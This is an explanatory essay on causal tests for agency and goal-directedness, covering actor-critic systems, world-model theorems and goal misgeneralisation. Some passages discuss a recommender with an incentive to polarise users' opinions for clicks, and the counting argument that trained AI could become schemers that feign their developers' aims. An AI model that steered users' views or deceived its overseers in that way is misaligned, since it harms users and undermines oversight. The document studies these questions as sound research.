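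If the experimenter now polishes the ice, the two average rewards swap. The critic's best estimates change with them, so there is an edge from the state mechanism *S̃* to the critic's rule *Q̃*. But if the experimenter makes the critic keep its old estimates, the actor keeps heading right, although it now gets the cheese only 30 per cent of the time. So there is no edge from *S̃* to the actor's rule *Ã*, because the ice affects the actor only through the critic.

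The terminal edges show each part's goal. The edge from *S̃* isn't terminal, because the critic stops responding to the ice once the reward no longer depends on the state. But the critic responds to the rule for its score, *W*, as an end in itself. The actor responds to the rule for *Y* in the same way, even if the critic's score no longer depends on *Y*. The terminal edges therefore connect *A* with *Y*, and *Q* with *W*, but don't connect the two pairs, so Algorithm 2 identifies two agents.

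This result answers an objection that the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised privately with the team in 2019. He questioned whether causal influence diagrams give reliable conclusions about incentives, because a reasonable-looking diagram of this system gives a wrong one. In that diagram the critic is the only agent, with *Q* as its decision and *W* as its utility, and the actor's choice is a chance variable. Everitt and colleagues had defined an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable if it can influence its utility through that variable. This requires the variable to lie on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. The only such path here is *Q* → *Y* → *W*, which doesn't include the state or the reward. The analysis would therefore imply that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, even though it is trained to obtain reward.

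Kenton and colleagues trace the error to the diagram, which should have shown *A* as a decision and *Y* as its utility. The corrected diagram shows why the conclusion doesn't follow, but not what the right conclusion is. The definition of the incentive covers only a single agent, and applying it to the actor and the critic separately wouldn't help, since each agent's utility lies on a path that includes neither the state nor the reward. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the analysis needs a new concept of incentives for several agents, to capture the joint influence of the actor and the critic.

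A simpler description gives the expected answer. If the model includes only *A*, *S* and *R*, the graph is *A* → *S* → *R*. The procedure finds one agent that decides on *A* and wants *R*, and this agent has an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this diagram accurate too, only less detailed. The number of agents can therefore depend on how much detail the description includes. Kenton wrote in the comments that he expected the presence of some agent to be more robust to such changes than the number of agents, but that he had no results on this.

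Leventov also preferred a single agent, though for a different reason. He worked from the version of the actor-critic algorithm in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, and suggested treating the critic as part of the mechanism behind the actor's decision. The critic would then not be an object-level variable, so it couldn't be an agent. The algorithms can't settle this disagreement, because the modeller sorts the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms before applying them.

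### A recommender that optimises a model of its user

The diagram of the recommendation system can mislead even when all its labels are right, whereas the mistake in the actor-critic case was in the labels. Everitt and colleagues started from a system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks. One can test for an incentive to change opinions by imagining that the user sees the usual posts but holds the opinions that different posts would have produced. If the number of clicks would then be different, changing opinions is a way for the system to raise its score. The designers worried that the system would use polarising posts to make users click more predictably.

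The diagram for the redesigned system, which maximises predicted clicks instead, has five variables. *H*₁ is the user's initial opinion, *M* is a model of that opinion, *D* is the content the system recommends using the model, *H*₂ is the user's opinion afterwards, and *U* is the predicted number of clicks, which depends on *M* and *D*. No arrow leads from *H*₂ to *U*, so the analysis finds no incentive to change the user's opinion.

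This conclusion depends on where the click predictions come from. Suppose the designers fitted them to records of past users, and polarising posts had made those users more extreme. Of the users who saw polarising posts, 80 per cent went on to click, against 50 per cent of those who saw neutral ones. The fitted model predicts more clicks for polarising posts, so the system recommends them. If people had been less easily swayed, and only 40 per cent of those who saw polarising posts had clicked, the model would predict more clicks for neutral posts and the system would recommend those instead. Changing how people's opinions respond to posts therefore changes the system's policy, even though the current user's changed opinion never enters the score.

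In the mechanised graph, this influence appears as a path from *H̃*₂, the rule by which content changes opinions, through *Ũ* to *D̃*. If the experimenter keeps the click model fixed, changing *H̃*₂ has no effect on the policy, so all the influence runs through the fitting of the model. The edge from *H̃*₂ to *Ũ* isn't terminal, so Algorithm 2 doesn't treat the click predictions as a decision and returns the same diagram that Everitt and colleagues drew. Algorithm 3 doesn't recover this edge when it converts the diagram back, because it draws mechanism edges only into the policies behind decisions, and *U* is not a decision. This is the case in which converting a mechanised graph to a diagram and back doesn't reproduce it, because *Ũ* receives a mechanism edge but no terminal one.

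The problem does not necessarily refute the original proposal. An earlier presentation of it, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), already required that the click predictions ignore the effect of changed opinions. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt's team probably had such a procedure in mind, and cite a later paper that describes one. But the condition appeared only in the text, not in the diagram. Leventov would also have drawn this graph differently, and he too thought that the edge depends on the procedure. He noted that if the system predicts clicks from the user's preferences by a fixed formula, a change in how people react needn't change the formula.

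That later paper, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), tests the idea in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike devised in 2020. A population of neural networks recommends topics to a sample of simulated users and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who receive good recommendations become more active, so they appear in the sample more often. With ordinary training, the systems gradually encourage predictable users to use the platform and to develop still more predictable tastes. Removing the incentive to do this in training slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not make the system safe. Preferences drift faster when users see the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender will often show them the same topic even if it has no incentive to change their preferences. The adaptation test can distinguish steering from a side effect, because a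 system that is steering people's tastes would change its policy if those tastes responded differently to what people saw.

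## How the definition expresses one end reached by different means

Equifinality means reaching a fixed end by varying means, and the mechanised graph represents both. The end is the variable that has a terminal edge to the policy, meaning an edge that remains when the variable has no downstream effects. The means are the variables that have only non-terminal edges to the policy. For the mouse, getting the cheese is the end and reaching a particular square is a means. The means vary when a mechanism intervention, such as polishing the ice for every trial, makes the mouse head left instead of right.

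### The mouse's success rates

In the table below, the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and only the ice changes. Each entry is the chance of getting the cheese.

| Chance that the mouse keeps its footing (*p*) | Always heads right | Always heads left | Adapts to the ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the original ice) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
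| 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 (the polished ice) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The polished ice is the clearest case of equifinality, because switching to the left restores the original 0.70.

In the other rows, the mouse's best possible result changes. At *p* = 0.5 the mouse's choice makes no difference to where it ends up, so no policy gets more than 0.50. At *p* = 0.4 the mouse switches direction, as an agent should, but gets the cheese less often than it did on the original ice. At *p* = 0 the mouse always slides the wrong way, so it can reach either square with certainty by heading for the other one, and it does better than before. Adapting means doing the best the new conditions allow, whether that is worse or better than the old result.

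### Responding without recovering the end

The adaptation definition requires that an agent would adapt its policy, but not that the new policy would work. Suppose a mouse dislikes cheese and heads for the square where it is less likely to find any. It goes left on the original ice and right on the polished ice, and gets the cheese 30 per cent of the time on both. Its policy responds to the ice and to the cheese rule in the same experiments as the ordinary mouse's, so Algorithm 1 draws the same graph and Algorithm 2 labels *U* its utility. The graph shows that the mouse's behaviour responds to the cheese, but not whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it. The correctness theorem excludes this mouse by assuming that agents maximise their utility variables, so an experimenter who can't assume this also has to look at the success rates.

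MacDermott and colleagues include the missing part when they describe a man who would change how often he waters his lawn if the type of grass changed, in order to "still achieve his goal". They suggest measuring how effective an adaptation is by regret, which is how much less a policy achieves than the best available policy would. On the polished ice, the mouse that keeps heading right has a regret of 0.40 and the mouse that switches has none. The cheese-hating mouse has a regret of 0.40 on both kinds of ice if scored on cheese. A mouse also isn't penalized for conditions it can't overcome, since every policy has a regret of zero at *p* = 0.5.

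The definition also leaves out something that people ordinarily count as varying the means. Suppose the experimenter polishes the floor on half the trials, chosen at random, and the mouse can see the shine before it moves. A mouse that always heads right gets the cheese 50 per cent of the time. A mouse that heads right on dull ice and left on shiny ice gets it 70 per cent of the time on either kind. Most people would say that the second mouse reaches one end by two means. But it follows a single rule, which is still the best one if the experimenter polishes the floor on nine trials out of ten. So there is no edge from the frequency of polishing to the policy, and changing the frequency doesn't make the mouse adapt.

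Taking the bus when the trains stop doesn't show that a commuter is an agent if the commuter was following the rule "train, else bus, else walk" all along. To find out, the experimenter has to change what the options lead to, for instance by sending the bus to another part of town. The equivalent for the mouse is to make shiny ice the less slippery kind. A mouse that learns from experience will come to head right on shiny ice. A device with the two responses stored in it would match the mouse on both floors before the change, but would keep its old responses afterwards.

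So the ordinary notion of equifinality and the definition each cover cases that the other doesn't. A system that behaves flexibly under a fixed rule reaches the same end by different means without changing its policy, while the cheese-hating mouse changes its policy without reaching the end that the graph appears to assign to it.

### Redirectability

Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), starts from the end instead of the policy. His optimising system includes both the optimiser and what it optimises, and the whole moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. A marble and its bowl fit this description. Flint adds the property of redirectability, which is roughly whether a small change to the system would send it towards a different target. Giving the marble a new resting place would require reshaping the bowl, whereas moving a piece of cheese is enough to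 send the mouse to another square.

Redirectability is the ability to pursue a different end, while equifinality is the ability to reach the same end by different means. MacDermott and colleagues make the same distinction in causal terms. They define a system's robustness by the changes to its environment that it can adapt to, and its retargetability by the changes to its utility that it can adapt to. A system can have one without the other. A thermostat is retargetable because turning its dial gives it a new target, but it isn't robust to someone rewiring the heater to cool the room, since it will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold.

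Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but doubt that an experimenter could use redirectability to identify which variable is the decision. Changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up. Replacing the ice with a slope down to the left would send the mouse to a different square, even though the ice makes no decisions. The adaptation test avoids this problem because it checks whether the rule for one variable responds to a change in the rule for another.

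It is less clear what counts as a new end in the mechanised graph, because that depends on which variables the modeller includes. In the model with only *D*, *X* and *U*, the cheese's position is part of the rule for the utility, so moving the cheese looks like giving the mouse a new end. If the modeller adds a variable *C* for the square that holds the cheese, so that *U* is 1 when *X* and *C* match, the mouse responds to the rule for *C* only because *C* affects whether it eats. It stops responding if the experimenter feeds it on every trial, so the edge from *C*'s mechanism is not terminal. In this model, moving the cheese is a change of circumstances, and heading left to find it is a new means to the old end. Only a change in what counts as success, such as rewarding the mouse for avoiding the cheese, would change the end.

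### What low regret requires an agent to have learned

The definition asks only whether a system's policy would respond. A stricter version would ask for a good response to each of a large set of changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, work out what a system must have learned to meet this standard. They start from the same idea of an agent but count a system as adapting only if it has low regret after the change. Their theorems rest on these conditions:

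- The agent makes one decision, and the decision has no effect on anything else that matters to its utility. Predicting and classifying are like this. The mouse's decision is not, because its choice affects its position.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves. If one action were best everywhere, adapting would require no knowledge.
- The changes include every local intervention, which alters a variable's value without consulting any other variable, for example by fixing it or reversing it. They also include every random mixture of such interventions.
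- The agent knows which change has taken place. This makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs here it would also need for unannounced changes.

The first theorem concerns agents that respond optimally to all these changes. Someone who knows the utility function and sees only such an agent's policies can work out the complete causal model of the variables that influence the utility, including those the agent never observes. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning all but finely tuned exceptions. In one such exception, a variable affects how much the utility varies but never its average, so changing that variable gives the agent no reason to act differently.

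The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent is indifferent between two actions. For example, a second agent could bet on where the mouse will end up and win 1 for a correct bet. The bet has no effect on the mouse, so the first condition holds. The experimenter tells the bettor that the mouse will have to head right on the original ice with probability *q*, and that the experimenter will otherwise set it down on the left. The bettor can't see which happens. Betting on the right wins with probability 0.75*q*, so a perfect bettor switches from left to right when 0.75*q* reaches 0.5, at *q* = 2/3. An observer who didn't know how slippery the ice was could watch for the switch and calculate the 0.75 as 0.5 ÷ (2/3).

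When the observer repeats the experiment with a mouse that has to head left, the mouse ends up on the right with probability 0.25. Since the two probabilities differ, the observer can conclude that the mouse's direction influences its position. Richens and Everitt do this for one variable after another, working back from the utility, until they have the whole graph and all its probabilities.

Their second theorem allows for imperfect agents. If the bettor's regret never exceeds 0.05, the bettor must switch somewhere between *q* = 0.63 and *q* = 0.70, and the observer can place the mouse's chance of keeping its footing between 0.71 and 0.79. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. A third theorem gives the converse, that someone with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies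 for any of these changes.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment, and who has to judge at once which patients are most at risk. To do this well whatever the treatment, the doctor must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms, not just which symptoms usually occur together.

The procedure is almost the reverse of the one for discovering agents, because Richens and Everitt take the decision and the utility as given, observe only the policy, and recover everything else. Their result depends on far more than passing the adaptation test. The mouse adapts perfectly to the ice if it can tell whether *p* is above or below 0.5, and a single switch of direction shows only that it has learned this. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned a less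 complete model. They also expect the theorems to extend to decisions that affect the environment, since the first condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

### From new conditions to new goals

The 2024 theorems are about robustness, with one utility and many environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal, which is closer to retargetability. The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. The agent's actions may affect the environment, provided that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time.

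The agent's failure rate δ limits how far it falls short. For every goal up to depth *n*, it must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy. The theorem then says that its policy determines the probability *P* of each transition, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

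Suppose the mouse can walk back to the middle square and try again as often as it likes, and that it always does at least 90 per cent as well as the best policy. If *P* = 0.75, the error in the estimate is at most 0.20 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.065 for up to 101 steps and about 0.02 for up to 1,001 steps. Even if an agent usually fails, its policy must encode an accurate model if it keeps to a fixed failure rate on long enough goals.

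The proof again finds the point where the agent switches its choice. The agent must try the same action *n* times, and it succeeds either by getting a certain outcome at most *r* times or by getting it more than *r* times. Its actions show which of the two it has chosen. If a mouse must head right 100 times and the outcome is ending up on the right, a perfect agent chooses "more than *r*" while *r* is small and switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches 75. The experimenter learns from this that the probability of ending up on the right after heading right is about 0.75.

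This result requires multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next action, even if its policy puts no useful limit on the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The mouse with one move per trial is such an agent when its surroundings don't change.

Another test of the method used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

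Coping with new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a scent and the cheese always appear at the same moment. To reach different goals, an agent only needs to predict how often they occur together after each action. To also cope with someone spraying the scent, it needs to know that the cheese causes the scent and not the other way round.

People often quote an older claim of this kind, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), as saying that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy. Such a policy could take the same action in every state, so it need not involve a model of the system.

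Richens and colleagues also stress the limits of the newer result. It shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and it doesn't settle what the agent knows. It covers only agents that see the complete state, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues give the term an exact meaning, an estimate of the transition probabilities with a bounded error. But that meaning is modest, because it requires only that an outsider could extract the estimate by asking the right questions.

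### Goals as parts and goals as patterns

The theorems show what a highly adaptive system has learned about the world, but not whether it has a goal in any sense beyond behaving as if it did. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) distinguishes two positions on this. Goal realism is, roughly, the view that a goal is a real part of a system that causes its behaviour, as if the system had a slot for the goal and a general-purpose planner that pursues whatever is in the slot. Goal reductionism is the view that talk of a system's goals summarises patterns in its behaviour, and that no separate goal produces them.

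Belrose and Pope attack an argument that AI systems might become schemers, which would pretend to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. According to this counting argument, a schemer could have any of many different goals, while a system that doesn't scheme must have harmless ones, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. The argument needs some principle of indifference that spreads probability evenly over the possible goals, and Belrose and Pope reject that principle. In a later comment, Belrose described the section on goal realism as a fallback for readers who still accept some version of it. In her view, the most plausible way to save the counting argument is to combine goal realism with the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted principle, which allows even probabilities only over the possibilities that are most basic in explaining the rest. Under that principle,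 one may count goals only if they explain behaviour rather than summarise it.

A realist can take a passed adaptation test as evidence that something represents the end, but not as proof that the system contains a goal slot. The same switch from right to left could come from a mouse that pictures the cheese and plans a route to it, or from one whose habits grow stronger when food follows, and the terminal edge would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a realist would have to change the supposed representation of the goal inside the mouse and check whether the mouse then competently pursued something else. The 2025 theorem doesn't help here, because its agents receive their goals from outside.

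For a reductionist, having a goal is nearly the same as passing the test. MacDermott and colleagues lean this way when they suggest defining a goal by the mechanism interventions to which a system adapts. But a reductionist has no reason to assume that the system would also adapt to changes nobody has tried. A mouse that has learned to deal with two kinds of ice may fail to adapt when the experimenter puts up a wall, and on this view its goal would then be narrower than "getting the cheese".

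The realist and the reductionist also interpret a failed test differently. The realist can say that the mouse wanted the cheese but hadn't noticed the new ice, or was bad at working out what to do about it. The reductionist can explain a single failure in the same way, but if the mouse never adapts to anything, there is no pattern of adaptation to call a goal.

The realist and the reductionist disagree most about how a system will respond to changes unlike any it has met before. If one inner goal drives all the behaviour, the realist should expect the system to find new means when the old ones fail, as far as its knowledge allows. The reductionist expects it to adapt only to about the range of changes that its learning prepared it for. Success under many unfamiliar changes would therefore favour the realist somewhat, though a reductionist could reply that the learning had been unusually general.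 Richens and Everitt's theorems narrow the disagreement, since a system with low regret under every such change must have learned a causal model of its surroundings, whatever its internal design. The theorems don't show that the system also has a goal to apply the model to, which the realist's kind of planner would need.

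## Whether the adaptation belongs to the training process or the trained network

Kenton and colleagues treat humans as agents because humans usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions will have different consequences. A thermostat is a borderline case because its status depends on whether one counts the people who designed it.

A thermostat doesn't adapt when somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a thermostat that switches the heater on when the room is too warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count this larger system as an agent.

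Kenton and colleagues reason the same way about reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would usually produce a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. The trained policy is generally not an agent, because its weights no longer change. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

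In his comments on the post by Kenton and colleagues, Leventov expected most readers to find this strange, because people think of agents as physical objects. A thermostat together with its design history is a physical object only in theories that treat a process as an object extended in time. There is also a practical difficulty, because training is usually over by the time anyone asks whether a network is an agent, and the network is what will act.

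Other definitions also exclude the thermostat, without referring to its designers. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), for example, defines "functional agency" as freedom to choose the means to a given goal.

On this account, agency comes in degrees, and a device that can't respond to changes in the effects of its actions has none. The example of a system that can is a robot hand that changes its policy when one of its grippers becomes less responsive to commands.

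### Reading the policy off a repeated game

Whether a system "changes its policy" depends on what counts as its policy. Commenting on the post by Kenton and colleagues, Everitt wrote that they should perhaps have put more emphasis on an appendix that shows how to separate policies from actions by looking at a repeated game. The appendix uses the example of a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options called arms.

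Suppose arm A pays out with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.3. In round one the algorithm picks an arm at random. In round two it stays with that arm if it paid out and switches if it didn't, so it picks A with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. The model has an arm *X* and a reward *U* for each round, each with its own mechanism. The mechanism for the round-two arm, *X̃*², is the policy for that round, and it depends on what happened in round one.

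As before, the modeller leaves round one's events out of the graph and merges the two copies of each rule, which gives the edge *Ũ* → *X̃*. Observing the merged policy means observing the round-two policy, after the algorithm has learned something. An intervention on a merged variable sets both copies. For the reward rule, this means swapping the arms' payout rates in both rounds, which lowers the probability of picking A in round two to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. If the experimenter swaps the rates only in round two, that probability stays at 0.75, and the average reward in that round falls from 0.675 to 0.425.

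The edge is also terminal, because the reward has no children to cut off and so the policy still responds. If the experimenter makes both arms pay out at the same rate *r*, the choice of arm has no effect, and the algorithm picks A with probability 0.5*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*) = 0.5 for any *r*. The procedure therefore labels the arm a decision and the reward a utility.

But the only thing that changes in this algorithm is its memory of the last round. Its rule, "stay after a payout, otherwise switch", is fixed, so a modeller could treat both rounds as one run. The first arm and the first reward would then be observations available for its second choice. The policy would be the rule, which is the same for all payout rates, so the graph would have no mechanism edge and no agent.

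Everitt presented the repeated game as a natural way to divide the variables, given only the object-level ones. The repeated game settles the division once the modeller has decided what counts as one round. Anything that carries over between rounds has to be part of the policy, whether a change to a network's weights or a note in its memory. If the modeller makes the round longer, the same memory becomes something the system observes.

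### Three networks and the same question

Suppose a network is trained to get cheese in a corridor of three squares. The floor isn't slippery and the cheese is always on the left, so the network learns to always go left. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the right after training, the network still goes left, so it doesn't seem to be an agent.

A different network trains in the same corridor but receives the cheese's position as an input, and it learns to head for the cheese wherever the cheese is. When the experimenter moves the cheese, this network goes right and gets it. Many people would call this network an agent. But its rule, "head for the cheese", hasn't changed, so if the causal model includes the cheese's position as an observation, there is no mechanism edge.

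Leaving the cheese's position out of the model doesn't make this network an agent either. Its policy is then just how often it goes each way. If the cheese's chance of being on the right falls from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, so does the network's chance of going right, which gives an edge from the cheese rule to the policy. But if the experimenter carries the network's character to the right-hand square on every trial, the network still tries to head for the cheese, although its choice has no effect. The edge therefore isn't terminal, and the procedure doesn't label the direction a decision. The network also doesn't adapt if the controls are reversed, so that heading left leads to the right-hand square. It then misses the cheese every time, whereas a retrained network would get it every time.

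The last case is a language model with fixed weights that controls a character in a simulated world. The experimenter lowers gravity. The model receives reports that the character's jumps go further, reasons about the cause and starts to make shorter jumps. Its behaviour has changed to suit the new consequences of its actions, though its weights have stayed the same.

The verdict on each network depends on what one treats as its policy:

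| Network | The fixed rule from everything it has received to its next action | How it acts after what it has received in this run | What training would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | Doesn't adapt | Doesn't adapt | Adapts |
| Heads for the cheese | Doesn't adapt | Adapts to the cheese, but not to reversed controls | Adapts |
| Reasons about gravity | Doesn't adapt | Adapts | Adapts |

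Only the middle column distinguishes between the three networks. The fixed rule never adapts in a frozen network, however flexible the network's behaviour. Requiring the rule to adapt would also exclude the mouse on the ice, whose way of learning can be written as one fixed rule from all its past trials to its next direction. If human learning follows some fixed law, the same requirement would exclude humans, whom Kenton and colleagues regard as clear cases of agents. What training would produce, however, adapts in almost every case. Using that as the test would make a hammer and its makers together an agent, since they would have made it differently if nails were softer.

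Richens and Everitt don't need to choose between these readings, because they count a system as adapting whether it applies what it learned in training to the new environment, which they call generalisation, or trains again there. Their theorem concerns a policy that takes the change in the environment as an input, and they point out that one can always write down such a policy for a system that retrains. In the corridor, this policy is "go left if the cheese is usually on the left, and right if it is usually on the right". The theorem shows what this combined policy encodes, which is much more than an always-left network encodes, since that network is only one part of it.

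### Adapting with fixed weights

Researchers have been building networks that learn without changing their weights since at least 2016, when Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each published work on recurrent meta-reinforcement learning. In this approach, researchers train a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory from one step to the next, on many related tasks. The network receives its own past observations, actions and rewards as input, so training favours weights that help it learn new tasks quickly. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. Such a network resembles the stay-or-switch algorithm, except that its rule came from training.

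*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes later systems in which a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, received records of several attempts at a task and used them to work out what the task was, explore and improve its policy. Nikulin and colleagues extended this in 2025 to large collections of learning histories. Agents built on language models reuse their experience as written reflections, stored memories and workflows. All of these systems adapt through the model's input or an external memory, not through lasting changes to its weights.

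In robotics, *Zeva* (2026) presents a policy that learns from the effects of its own actions while its weights stay fixed. The policy, π(*a* | *o*, *g*, *M*), gives the probability of action *a* given the robot's observation *o*, its goal *g* and a record *M* of how its earlier actions turned out. *Zeva* keeps the weights fixed partly because gradient updates are too slow to change the policy between attempts.

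The formula has two readings. If *M* is an input like the observation, π is one fixed rule. If *M* is part of what defines the policy, the robot gets a new rule for acting, π_M(*a* | *o*, *g*), each time the record grows. Both readings give the same probabilities, so measuring the robot's behaviour cannot show which is right. Some rival methods that *Zeva* discusses fall between a frozen network and a retrained one, because they update a small set of fast-changing weights or a memory module during use.

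A system can also learn of a change by reading about it. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) describes an agent that predicts what an action will do in a company's software, where the effects depend on rules that differ between customers. A frozen language model looks up the relevant rules and predicts the outcome without carrying out the action, so the same agent works for different customers of one platform without modification. Switching to a customer whose rules the model can look up resembles a mechanism intervention announced in advance. But the agent only predicts consequences, and the adaptation test also requires a choice that depends on them.

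*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) is more sceptical of learning from context, arguing that the map from context to output is fixed and only the input varies. This corresponds to the strictest column of the table, and the argument that this standard would also exclude the mouse applies here too. The paper is about curiosity, which it argues requires a system's predictions to improve from what it observes and its actions to aim at that improvement.

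The more serious challenge is the paper's empirical claim that current tool-using language-model agents do not measurably improve a prediction from their observations. The paper cites work in which agents discovered information about their environment but failed to act on it. A model that detected the lower gravity but kept jumping as before would fail the adaptation test, even if the experimenter treated everything the model had read as part of its policy. So although a frozen network can adapt in principle, each network needs its own test, with changes that its training didn't cover.

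### When the network pursues something else

Treating the training process as the agent can also give the wrong goal for the trained network. In the corridor where the cheese was always on the left, the always-left network and the cheese-following network both got the cheese every time, so the reward did not favour either. If the cheese is then on the right 90 per cent of the time, the always-left network gets it only 10 per cent of the time. Yet when the training process is tested, the procedure labels the cheese as the utility for both networks, because if the experimenter moves the cheese before training, the process produces a network that gets it in the new place.

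The problem is worse when the network is skilled. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the networks still got past the obstacles but tended to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

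An experimenter could easily miss the difference. While the coin is always at the end of the level, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end are the same in every run, so swapping one for the other before training would change nothing. To find out which one the training process responds to, the experimenter has to put the coin elsewhere during training, and the process then produces networks that go for the coin. This doesn't show what a network from the original training will do, and to find that out the experimenter has to move the coin after training.

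Kenton and colleagues wanted to detect agents partly because they were concerned about systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend, such as a network that runs expertly to the wrong place. But their test finds the goal the designers rewarded when it is applied to the training process, and generally finds no agent when it is applied to the frozen network. Neither result describes such a network. Treating the network's behaviour within a run as its policy comes closer, because the experimenter can then change the level and see which features the network tracks.

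### Inherited agency and proper agents

Carey raised a similar problem for living things. Besides the spinal reflex, he considered an ant that decides to fight. He asked whether the decision comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle has to be to count. He pointed out that an action can't literally cause itself through its consequences, so only a representation of those consequences can shape a policy. One therefore has to decide which of the policy's causes count as such representations.

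Everitt answered that the ant, like the reflex, reflects a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. He then suggested a further category, "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and not only through the evolution, design or training that made them. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He called his thoughts on this half-developed.

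Everitt's reason for including humans suggests a criterion, which is whether the process that made a system has to run again before the system can adapt. The origin of the ability can't be what matters, since evolution gave humans their ability to learn. By this criterion, a recurrent network that learns new tasks with fixed weights is a proper agent, at least for the kinds of change it can handle. The network that always goes left isn't, since only retraining would make it go right. The cheese-following network is in between, because it can cope with moved cheese but not with reversed controls.

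*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter criterion for agency than Everitt's. It holds that a designer, or metaphorically nature, sets the first goals of every autonomous system, but that agents can develop new goals while pursuing those. For example, a capuchin monkey that needs food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and some octopuses have learned to hunt together with certain fish. A network that adjusts its jumps to weaker gravity has found a new way to pursue an existing goal, but need not have acquired a new one.

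MacDermott and colleagues suggest the nearest thing to a formal account of proper agents. They adopt Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. For example, a species may evolve warmer fur, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. They write that language models probably belong in the last group, because the models learn many things from humans in their initial training and people can teach them some things in a prompt. To measure the speed of adaptation, they propose extending the causal framework with mechanism interventions at different timescales, such as evolutionary and human ones.

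On this proposal, one would ask how long a change has to last before a system responds, rather than just whether the system adapts. The always-left network responds only to changes that last through a new round of training, while the stay-or-switch algorithm responds after one round. MacDermott and colleagues sketch the idea in a few sentences and give no definitions. In a footnote about preferences over one's own preferences, they also suggest adding a layer of mechanisms that govern other mechanisms. Such a layer might also represent a training process that sets the weights, which in turn determine how the network adapts during a run.

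*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) derives the speed of adaptation mathematically for populations of AI systems, but does not use it to define agency. It compares Darwinian evolution, in which better-adapted lineages spread, with Lamarckian evolution, in which lineages also pass on what they learn, and with evolution in which an agent searches for improved variants. The rarer the adapted lineage is when the environment changes, the more generations Darwinian evolution needs to adapt. The expected times for the other two stay fairly stable even when that lineage is very rare. Results like these could help make the timescales more concrete, but they don't establish at which speed a system stops inheriting its agency.

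In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) later used causal games to study a different question about where agency is located, namely when several simpler agents together form a single agent with its own goals. They judge this from behaviour, by whether one can view the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed. Everitt's idea of a proper agent, by contrast, still seems to lack a formal definition.

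## Counterexamples to the definition

People disagree about whether a frozen network is an agent, so it can't show that the adaptation definition is wrong. A counterexample has to be something that clearly isn't an agent but meets the definition, or something that clearly is an agent but doesn't meet it. Some counterexamples challenge the informal definition of agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. Others challenge only the algorithms, which also depend on the modeller's choice of variables, the available experiments and the five assumptions.

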